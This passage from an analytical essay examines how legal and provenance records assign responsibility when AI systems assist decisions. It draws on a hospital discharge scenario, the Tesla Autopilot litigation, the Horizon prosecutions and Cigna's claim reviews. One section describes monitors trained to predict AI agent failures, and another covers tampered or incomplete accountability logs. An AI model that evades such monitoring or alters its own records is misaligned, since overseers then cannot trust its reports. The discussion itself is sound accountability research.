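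In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. The number of potential members was very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. In the 2024 decision Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and in 2025 Lin decided only that the applicants' claims were similar enough to go forward together. Neither ruling established that the software discriminated or that Workday was an agent.

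### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in excusing the person at the controls. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in immediately. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives as its *authorised self-driving entity*.

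While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, or *user-in-charge*, commits no offence if the car speeds or otherwise drives illegally. They still have duties unrelated to steering, including insuring the car and staying fit to drive. The car can issue a *transition demand* for them to take over. They regain ordinary legal responsibility only after a set period, which must be long enough for them to take control. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

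Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend its authorisation. The company can also commit a crime by hiding or misstating safety information, but it does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability. A 2018 law makes it easier for injured people to get compensation, because the car's insurer must pay first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could lead drivers to think a car is self-driving when it is not. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

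In Britain, a car that needs a human monitor cannot qualify for authorisation. Uber's test car in Tempe, a prototype monitored by Rafaela Vasquez, would therefore not have qualified. In British trials of unauthorised vehicles, the safety driver remains subject to ordinary driving law, so someone in Vasquez's position could still be prosecuted.

This model is hard to copy outside driving. At any moment either the car or the person is driving, and data recorders can help show which. But a doctor and a program may both contribute to a single diagnosis, without one handing over to the other. The Act also removes the human safeguard and requires the system to be safe without it, which few developers of decision-support software would be willing to promise.

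### An invented hospital discharge

Suppose a private hospital starts using a new program in early 2027. Each morning the program marks patients as ready to go home, and a doctor from an independent practice must approve each discharge. One morning it marks a 68-year-old man as ready two days after surgery. The doctor has 40 patients to review and approves the recommendation in a few seconds, without noticing a falling blood count in the file. That night the man bleeds internally, and he survives with a permanent disability.

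The man was taking blood thinners. The developer had tested the program on very few patients who take them, and the program underestimates their risk of bleeding. The developer did not tell the hospital this. Its contract caps its liability and makes the hospital responsible for checking every recommendation. The man's medical costs and lost earnings come to 400,000 euros or dollars, and his pain and suffering to 100,000.

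Under the EU Product Liability Directive, the patient would sue the developer. Many surgical patients take blood thinners, so the public can expect a discharge program to be safe for them, and this one is probably defective. The court could order the developer to produce its test results and would presume a defect if it refused. The doctor's carelessness would not reduce the patient's claim, and the cap would not apply to him. The developer would owe him the full 500,000 if national law compensates pain and suffering. It could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital or the doctor.

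Under the GDPR, as the SCHUFA ruling interprets it, the patient could argue that the program had in effect made the decision. It would not be enough to show that the hospital's doctors approve 98% of its recommendations, because the program may usually be right. But if they approve recommendations that the patient's own file contradicts at nearly the same rate, they are drawing strongly on the program. He would then have a good argument that its output was an automated decision, although no contract depended on it as one did in SCHUFA. If he succeeded, the hospital would need a lawful basis for deciding this way, with stricter conditions because it used health data, and would owe him an explanation. He could claim compensation only if he showed that a breach of the GDPR had caused his injury, which is harder than making a case against the developer.

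**In California**, AB 316 would stop the developer, the hospital and the doctor from arguing in their defense that the program caused the harm on its own, but each could still blame the other two. Suppose a jury found all three negligent and put 50% of the fault on the developer, 35% on the hospital and 15% on the doctor. Under the state's general rules on shared fault, the man could collect the whole $400,000 of financial loss from any one of them. For the $100,000 of pain and suffering, each would owe only its own share, which is $50,000 for the developer, $35,000 for the hospital and $15,000 for the doctor.

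The developer's lawyers would therefore still have good reason to emphasize the falling blood count. If they persuaded the jury that any competent doctor would have noticed it, the doctor's share might rise to 60%. The hospital's lawyers would point to the missing test results, and the doctor's lawyers would point to the 40 patients. The jury would want to know how long the file was open and whether the blood count was on the screen to decide between these arguments, but the hospital may not have recorded either.

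## How provenance records could assign responsibility

In the discharge example, a provenance record could show the jury how long the doctor had the file open and what was on the screen. Some researchers hope to use such records to calculate each party's share of responsibility.

### The W3C PROV model

Many provenance systems build on *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard that describes a thing's history using three concepts. An *entity* is anything with some fixed features, such as a file or a discharge order. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions. Agents can be people, organisations or running software.

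Seven core relations connect them:

| Relation | Meaning | In the discharge example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | The doctor's review used the recommendation |
| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity | The program's morning run generated the recommendation |
| Communication | One activity uses something another produced | The morning run informed the review |
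| Derivation | One entity comes from another | The discharge order came from the recommendation |
| Attribution | An entity is ascribed to an agent | The discharge order is the doctor's |
| Association | An agent has a role in an activity | The doctor was the reviewer |
| Delegation | One agent acts for another, which keeps some responsibility | The doctor acted for an independent practice |

W3C's provenance model defines agents by their responsibility, but it does not settle who is to blame. In one of its examples, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a head of department, who acts for a university. All four are responsible in some way, but W3C does not specify "who bears responsibility and to what degree".

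Derivation is the hardest relation to record accurately. An artist may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, so W3C does not treat everything used in an activity as a source of the result. A doctor can also read a recommendation and then decide on other grounds. W3C does not specify how to tell whether something that was used contributed to the result. In the naviHealth litigation, the parties dispute whether physicians relied on the length-of-stay estimate, so a log entry either way would only record one side's claim.

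*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records kept by AI agents, separates what influenced a result from the evidence that supports it, because even a real influence may be a bad reason. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. None of the seven core relations in W3C's provenance standard expresses support or contradiction, but the standard allows extensions. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to AI agents and describes an earlier extension for the actions of people who steer a computer workflow.

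### Decision provenance and reviewability

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using provenance records to hold organisations to account. Decision provenance is information that exposes a "decision pipeline", the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects. The paper compares it to tracking goods through a supply chain. If a faulty sensor feeds one company's model, whose output feeds another's, an investigator could follow the data back to the sensor. The investigator could also use the records to clear a company that had acted properly.

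Provenance can be *disclosed* or *observed*. Disclosed provenance is what a program's designers chose to have it report, sometimes with notes that users add. Observed provenance is the activity that the surrounding platform records, whether or not the program's designers planned for it. A doctor's typed reason for a decision would be disclosed, while the platform could observe which pages the doctor opened. Observation catches more but produces huge records, and it cannot capture what somebody was thinking.

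Tracing the data would not reveal why the hospital gave one doctor 40 patients. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) covers such choices with the broader idea of *reviewability*. A process is reviewable if its technical and organisational records contain what a reviewer needs to assess the system, its context and its results. The paper takes this approach from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right.

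They divide the process into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. For the discharge program, a reviewer would want the purchase contract and the tests on patients who take blood thinners, as well as the log from that morning. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them. They should also describe what staff actually did, which often differs from the written procedure.

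Recording everything would fail these tests because it would expose patients' private information and could bury the important facts in material nobody has time to read.

### A record of the discharge decision

A record of the decision to send the 68-year-old man home might look like this. The details are invented. The last column relates each field to control and knowledge, the two usual conditions of moral responsibility.

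| Field | Entry | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 2.4, installed 11 January 2027 | Knowledge: which test results and warnings existed for this version |
| Inputs | Age 68, two days after surgery, normal temperature and blood pressure, takes a blood thinner; no blood count | Knowledge: what the program could not have taken into account |
| Recommendation | Ready for discharge | Knowledge: what advice the doctor had |
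| Stated confidence | 94% | Knowledge: whether the doctor had a reason for doubt |
| What the doctor saw | The summary page only; the falling blood count was on the results page | Knowledge: what the doctor knew and could have found out |
| Time spent | 6 seconds, from 8:41:07 to 8:41:13 | Control: whether the doctor checked, or could have |
| Action | Approved; the other options were to postpone or to ask a colleague | Control: whether the doctor could have decided otherwise |
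| Reason | "Agree with recommendation", chosen from a menu | Knowledge: what the doctor believed, if the entry is sincere |

The record supports part of the case against the doctor. The program had not used the blood count, which the doctor could have opened with one click, and the doctor could have postponed the discharge. Investigators can also use the record to examine the developer. They can ask for the tests of version 2.4, find out how few of the patients in those tests took blood thinners, and ask what justified a confidence of 94%.

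The record is less informative about the hospital, because it leaves out the workload. Suppose the doctor had an hour for the 40 patients, and the morning's log shows six seconds for each, or four minutes in total. If nothing else took up that hour, the doctor had 90 seconds per patient and cannot blame the hospital for the rush. If an emergency took up 55 minutes, the doctor had only seven and a half seconds per patient, and the hospital should explain why nobody else could take over the list.

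A record that logs the doctor's actions to the second but omits the staffing decision could create a moral crumple zone. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records may point to the wrong source of a problem. This is a serious risk in human-in-the-loop decisions because software records clicks automatically, but someone has to make an effort to record why a manager set a workload. The EU's logging rules for most high-risk systems do not expressly require a record of the click or of the manager's reasons.

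### False and incomplete records

Records help only if people can trust them. Fairweather, Wittner and colleagues (2020), in *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems*, point out that after a patient is harmed, the system's creator or owner has a motive to change or destroy the evidence. They propose that the system digitally sign each record, that an outside authority time-stamp it, and that someone other than the owner help store it in a form nobody can alter. Patients could check the records and keep copies. The discharged patient could then compare his copy with whatever the developer and hospital produced in court.

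These measures make it harder to tamper with an entry later, but they do not ensure that the entry was true when it was made. A signature shows only that a device performed a cryptographic operation on someone's behalf. If a colleague used the doctor's login, the hospital's record would wrongly name the doctor, and these measures would preserve the error.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also be true, which no automatic check of its contents can establish. A checking program that Brandes tested on deliberately damaged records rejected those missing a required field but accepted one whose most important fields were empty. It would presumably also accept an entry such as "Agree with recommendation", which does not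 explain the decision.

Brandes also describes a survey of 100 practitioners in which some said that colleagues had adjusted or falsified records kept for accountability. A doctor who knows that the hospital times each review could leave every file open for a minute while doing something else. Brandes cites another study showing that a log written only by the party under investigation cannot prove that nothing is missing. Few AI agents seem to have strong protection against tampering, since Wang and colleagues found little reporting of records designed to reveal it.

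### Hu and colleagues' proposal

Even a complete and accurate record of what the parties did does not divide responsibility between them. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate each party's share. The paper is mainly about AI agents that take many steps and use components from several companies, but its definitions can also cover a doctor and a hospital.

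They begin with each party's *causal contribution*, which is the chance of harm given what everybody did, minus the chance of harm if that party's relevant choices had been neutralised:

*contribution = P(harm) − P(harm with the party's choices neutralised)*

The party's role stays the same, as does everything else where that makes sense. A contribution counts only if a reasonably informed person in that role would have foreseen the harm, so a developer cannot escape responsibility by avoiding tests that might reveal problems.

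Three conditions turn contributions into shares:

- *Proportionality*: a party's share is proportional to its contribution if the harm was foreseeable to it, and zero otherwise.
- *Completeness*: all the shares, including any residual share left to institutions, add up to 100%.
- *Non-evasion*: a party that made a real and foreseeable contribution must have a share above zero, however complicated the system was.

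Suppose that 10% of patients like the man in the example suffer serious bleeding under the arrangements at the hospital. The figure would have been 2% if the developer had tested the program properly on patients who take blood thinners, 5% if the doctor had read the file, and 8% if the hospital had allowed more time. The contributions are therefore 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 0.15. If nothing is left to institutions, each share is the contribution divided by the total of those that count:

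| Party | Contribution | Share if all could foresee the harm | Share if the doctor could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.08 | 53% | 80% |
| Doctor | 0.05 | 33% | 0% |
| Hospital | 0.02 | 13% | 20% |

The first set adds up to 99% because of rounding. The second set might apply if, when the doctor approved the discharge, the laboratory had not yet reported the falling blood count and nothing else in the file suggested a problem.

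The contributions add up to more than the 10% chance of harm because they overlap. Some patients would have been safe if either the developer or the doctor had acted properly, and those patients count towards both contributions. Assuming better conduct would never have caused a bleed that didn't otherwise happen, better conduct by the developer would have prevented eight of every ten bleeds, by the doctor five and by the hospital two.

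Dividing by the total removes this overlap, which makes sense for compensation because the patient should not receive more than he lost. It makes less sense for blame, because the doctor's share would rise from 33% to 71% if the developer could not have foreseen the harm, even though the doctor would have been no more careless.

### Choosing the comparison

The chances in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Hu and colleagues call the contribution a "theoretical anchor" rather than something directly observed. They suggest approximating it from logs, by replaying events with one thing changed or by removing components in controlled tests. A hospital could feed the man's data into a corrected version of the program and see whether it still recommended discharge, but it could not rerun the doctor's decision under the same conditions.

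Randomly giving some doctors extra time to check results would be a fairer test of the hospital's contribution than comparing patients whose doctors opened the results page with patients whose doctors did not. Doctors probably open that page more often for patients who already look ill, so the comparison could make checking appear dangerous.

Someone also has to decide what neutralising a choice means. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, define blame in a similar way, as the increase in the chance of harm compared with a named alternative action. If the action made harm less likely, they count the increase as zero. Their definition makes it obvious that the answer depends on the alternative. With the developer's and hospital's contributions unchanged, three possible comparisons for the doctor give these results:

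| What the doctor's conduct is compared with | Chance of serious bleeding | Developer | Doctor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole file | 5% | 53% | 33% | 13% |
| Doing what is possible in 90 seconds | 9% | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Having no doctor, so the program discharges patients itself | 12% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Hu and colleagues keep each party in its role, which seems to rule out the last row. Choosing between the other two rows requires deciding how much a doctor with 40 patients ought to do, which the developer, the doctor and the hospital were already arguing about. The calculation therefore makes their disagreement more precise without resolving it.

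### When either fault is enough

A more serious problem arises when two faults would each have been enough to cause the harm. In a version of the example that leaves out the workload, the doctor did not open the results page, and the hospital's software had also failed to load the latest blood count. The doctor would have seen the count only if both faults had been corrected. Correcting either one alone leaves the chance of bleeding at 10%, so the doctor and the hospital each have a contribution of zero. The developer's share becomes 100%, even though the doctor and the hospital were both careless.

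*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the same weakness in the "but-for" test, which courts often use to ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act. If lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire, the test identifies neither as a cause.

Halpern and Hana Chockler instead count how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on one party. If that number is *N*, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). When a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so each has a degree of 1. After an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. In the case of the missing blood count, one other fault would have to be corrected before the outcome depended on the doctor's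 or the hospital's. If looking at the count would certainly have prevented the discharge, each has a degree of 1/2. Because these degrees need not add up to 1, they suit blame better than fixed shares do.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, would also avoid the two zeros. It averages what each party adds over every order in which the faults could be corrected. Suppose correcting both faults lowers the chance of bleeding from 10% to 5%, but correcting only one has no effect. Whichever correction comes second then gets all the credit, so the doctor and the hospital average 2.5 percentage points each. Qi and colleagues object that this method can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the shared task, which may not match people's sense of who is responsible.

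The same formula would excuse a doctor who could truthfully say that someone else would have signed. Suppose a colleague who approves everything would have taken over the list if the doctor had refused. The man would have gone home anyway, so under the formula the doctor's contribution is zero. Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. Most people would say that Suzy broke it, and Halpern's definition gives the same result if the model includes whose rock hit the bottle. A provenance record helps here because it identifies who actually signed. But Halpern accepts that people can disagree about which model is right, so lawyers could still argue over what the model should include.

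### The share left to institutions

The shares so far assumed that institutions bore no responsibility. Hu and colleagues assign whatever responsibility the individual parties do not bear to the "institutional layer" if that layer had the authority and ability to close the gap, for instance through standards, certification or compensation, but failed to do so. In the discharge example, the institutional layer might be the regulator that let the program onto the market.

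The definition does not determine the size of the residual. If the contributions are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, a residual of zero gives the developer, doctor and hospital 53%, 33% and 13% of the responsibility. A residual of 40% gives them 32%, 20% and 8%. Both results, like the result for a residual of 90%, satisfy all three conditions, because the shares are proportional, add up to 100% including the residual, and leave every party with some responsibility.

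This matters most when one party turns out to bear no responsibility. If the doctor could not have foreseen the bleeding, the doctor's 33% could go to the developer and hospital, as in the earlier table, or it could become the residual. The developer would bear 80% in the first case and 53% in the second, for the same conduct. The calculation can give a single answer only after someone decides whether the regulator failed, and by how much.

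### Foreseeability as a human judgement

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people must decide what was foreseeable. They would have each party record its obligations and the limits on when it should step in before anyone uses the system. If a hospital had written down something else, it could not claim after an accident that it had expected the doctor to check every blood count. But a document drafted by the developer or hospital may, like the contracts discussed earlier, assign duties that the doctor has no time to carry out.

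The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Any surgeon can foresee that a patient might bleed after an operation, but hardly any could foresee that version 2.4 underestimates the risk for patients who take blood thinners. The doctor's share is 33% under the broad description and zero under the narrow one. Hilbert's five layers rely on foreseeing the kind of harm, not its exact form. This avoids the narrowest descriptions, but people still have to choose how to define the kind.

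This formula treats foreseeability as all or nothing, but knowledge usually comes in degrees. Halpern describes a method that averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible, or should have thought possible. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle is solely responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same method, if a sensible doctor would have seen a one-in-five chance that approving without looking would change the outcome, the degree of blame would be 1/5, though someone would still have to justify that estimate.

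Hindsight could distort this judgement, because a falling blood count looks more alarming once a patient has bled. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about companies that build advanced AI, proposes that reviewers judge a decision rather than its outcome. Companies would record a named person's decision, the evidence for it and any challenge to it before anyone acted on it. Someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly could then use the record to defend it. The paper adds that a record makes people answerable, but that they are accountable only if their explanation can lead to consequences, such as a correction or a penalty.

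Hu and colleagues also leave people to choose the weights of the dimensions, such as law, ethics and professional practice, that make up each party's share. They argue that setting the weights openly makes disagreements about values visible and easier to contest. That is a reasonable benefit, but two hospitals with identical records could choose different weights and so calculate different shares.

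### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could predict that an AI agent was about to fail. They used records from four benchmarks that cover tasks such as navigating websites and handling customer service requests. The monitors used only the first part of each run to score the risk that the agent would fail within a fixed number of further steps. The trained monitors did much better than random scoring or a language model with no special training for the task.

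The monitors could help stop an agent before it does damage, but they do not measure responsibility. They predict whether the agent will complete its task, not whether anybody will come to harm. The patterns they learned also tend to come before failure but do not necessarily cause it. In the customer service runs, one warning sign was an agent refusing or handing over a request that company policy did not allow. The refusal may have been correct even though the task then failed.

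Hu and colleagues attribute some of the warning signs to particular parties. In the website tasks, about half of the partial runs that contained a poorly aimed search were close to failure. They attribute these searches to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not set proper limits on what it retrieved, and a switch to an outside search engine to the platform operator. Both attributions are plausible, but the experiments did not test whether different choices by either party would have prevented the failures, and the paper does not calculate either party's share of responsibility.

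Researchers could test the method more directly by planting a known fault in one company's component and checking whether that company received the largest share of responsibility. They could then plant faults in two companies' components, each sufficient by itself to cause the failure, and check whether neither company received a share. When a doctor reviews the recommendation, researchers would also need to vary the doctor's time and information to separate the doctor's contribution from the hospital's.

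## What records have shown in practice

Any formula for dividing responsibility depends on an accurate record. Some of the best evidence on how well such records work comes from driving, because regulators require recorders in some automated cars and courts have used data from others.

### The recorder in cars with automated lane keeping

An automated lane keeping system steers a car within its lane and controls its speed. The driver doesn't have to watch the road constantly, but must take over when the car demands it. UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for approving these systems. It took effect in January 2021, and the treaty register of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. Under the text from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, every such car must have a recorder that makes an entry when:

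- the system is switched on or off, including whether the driver switched it off with the normal control or by steering, accelerating or braking
- the system demands that the driver take over, with the reason, such as a system failure, an unfastened seat belt or a driver who seems unavailable
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, or the system begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk
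- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. An invented record of a crash might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 22:14:03 | System switched on |
| 22:31:40 | System demands takeover because of a system failure |
| 22:31:46 | Driver overrides the system by steering |
| 22:31:49 | Collision detected |

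The system was driving until 22:31:46, and the driver had been in control for about three seconds when the car crashed. Without the record, the manufacturer could say that the driver had taken over much earlier, and the driver could say that the system had never signalled for a takeover.

The recorder's clock only has to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse for some crashes. In Tempe, Uber's software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The recorder also doesn't have to log what the car's sensors detected or where the driver was looking. A UNECE working group agreed that the data could be used to decide liability, but that this was not the recorder's main purpose.

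The regulation's rules on access are stronger. The data must survive a serious impact, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard port using the manufacturer's instructions. The recorder must also resist tampering. However, national law still determines who may see the data, and the recorder overwrites its oldest entries when its memory is full.

### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

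On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, on a mostly unlit two-lane road. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. It limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and was driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

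Autopilot, unlike the systems covered by Regulation 157, requires the driver to watch the road at all times. McGee was therefore legally the driver throughout, and a recorder that showed only who was in charge would have settled little about who was responsible.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the facts both sides accepted before the trial over a crash involving a car on Autopilot. The car detected and recorded a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and an SUV, but did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert without giving a cause.

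McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. He had received one strikeout on the fatal trip and was one warning away from another.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers poorly and failed to warn McGee or brake. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it elsewhere. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

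Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He had been speeding and looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. McGee had admitted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he could have avoided the crash if he had looked up. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

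### The missing crash data

After a serious crash, a Tesla compiles a "snapshot" of what its sensors detected and what its software did, and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla told them it had searched its servers and could not find the snapshot.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the data snapshot within moments of the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. A Tesla software engineer later testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database.

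The police still had the computers. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained them and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but he objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy of its contents and found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

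The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial on whether Autopilot was defective. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but found too little evidence of bad faith. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. Tesla's lawyer later called the company's handling of the data "clumsy".

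Each side then used the recovered data to support its own case. At a steady 62 mph, a car travels about 91 feet a second, which gives these approximate times:

| Event | Distance from the crash | Time before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have seen the junction | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the SUV, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| Video shows the car detecting a vehicle | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
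| Video shows the car detecting a pedestrian | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

Tesla's lawyer told the jury that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time, which is clearly right. The plaintiffs' lawyer correctly pointed out that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee, but a warning 1.9 seconds before the crash would probably have been too late for a man reaching for the floor to look up and stop. The plaintiffs had a stronger argument about the previous three months, when Tesla's software recorded repeated lapses of attention and kept letting McGee use Autopilot.

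### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $200 million in punitive damages, and that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it was also the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Jurors who blame a driver for his own injuries may be more willing to hold the manufacturer responsible when he injures someone else.

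Assigning one-third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to McGee seems reasonable. McGee ignored the road on purpose, if only for a few seconds, and Tesla knew that drivers did this and could have restricted where Autopilot worked. But nobody can tell from the data why the jury chose 33% rather than 20% or 50%. The dispute over the missing snapshot may have affected the figure. Tesla has argued that evidence about its handling of the data was irrelevant and turned the jury against it. If so, the 33% is a poor measure of Tesla's responsibility for the crash, because part of it was a penalty for what the company did afterward.

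Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the company, arguing that punitive damages make no sense when the jury mostly blamed the driver (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

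### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

In *Benavides*, the data was accurate, but somebody had to find it first. In the Horizon scandal, British courts convicted people based on unreliable computer records.

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Britain's Post Office from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, including those brought by other prosecutors. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was wrongly convicted of stealing about £74,000 and was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010.

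Some of the shortfalls existed only in Horizon. In 2015 a sub-postmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen froze and she pressed the button several times. Horizon entered the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely. In the early version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that were recorded as the sub-postmaster's own, so a sub-postmaster who checked the record would not have seen that someone else had made them.

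In 2019 the High Court ruled in a lawsuit by 555 sub-postmasters that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including that of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster. In 2024 Parliament took the highly unusual step of quashing most of the others by legislation, because reviewing them one at a time would have taken years.

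### The presumption that computers work properly

English law made the Post Office's cases easier to prove. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought the rule was impractical and let defendants raise technical objections to sound evidence. Courts then applied an older presumption that machines are working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the machine was reliable.

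The presumption makes sense for a clock or a set of scales, because people can usually see when one is broken, but much less sense for a large program that works for most branches and fails for a few. The defendants also had no realistic way to find evidence of a fault. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it even in the later lawsuit. Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon before her trial and did not get what they needed.

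In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from text messages or photographs, which a device merely stores. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had earlier proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known bugs, security audits and history of changes. This would take prosecutors little effort if the system was well run, since its developer should already have those documents. The European Union's Product Liability Directive takes nearly the opposite position to the presumption in civil cases. It requires disclosure and presumes a defect if the developer withholds the evidence.

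### Cigna's review times

An accurate record can still be misleading about whether anybody thought about a decision. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. The system compared each claim's procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed.

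The 1.2 seconds was an average, and some denials took less time. A former Cigna doctor said he could sign 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening a patient's file. The recorded times exposed this practice. Every denial had a doctor's name on it, so a log with only names and decisions would have looked normal.

Cigna responded that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for inexpensive tests and treatments, applied only after patients had received care, and helped doctors get paid faster. If the question is only whether a code appears on a list, a doctor's review adds nothing, whether it takes 1.2 seconds or an hour. But in that case Cigna had no reason to tell patients that a doctor had judged their treatment medically unnecessary. Records of how long UnitedHealth's physicians spent on their reviews might help settle whether they relied on nH Predict.

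Deployers can make approvals more informative by recording which documents the reviewer opened, preventing batch approvals, and asking for a provisional decision before showing the recommendation. Review times are better evidence that someone did not review a case than that they did, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a file can stay open unread. Planting known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did with its coding testers, is a better test of attention, though it measures how reviewers usually perform, not what one of them was thinking about a particular patient.

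### Clicks and design choices

The user's actions usually leave a fuller record than the developer's decisions. In *Benavides*, the data showed how far McGee had pressed the accelerator, when he last received a warning and how many times he had misused Autopilot, but not why Tesla let Autopilot run on a road that its manual advised against. The plaintiffs had to investigate this through documents and testimony, years after the engineers had made the choice. The car also recorded no cause for its last action, which was to switch Autopilot off.

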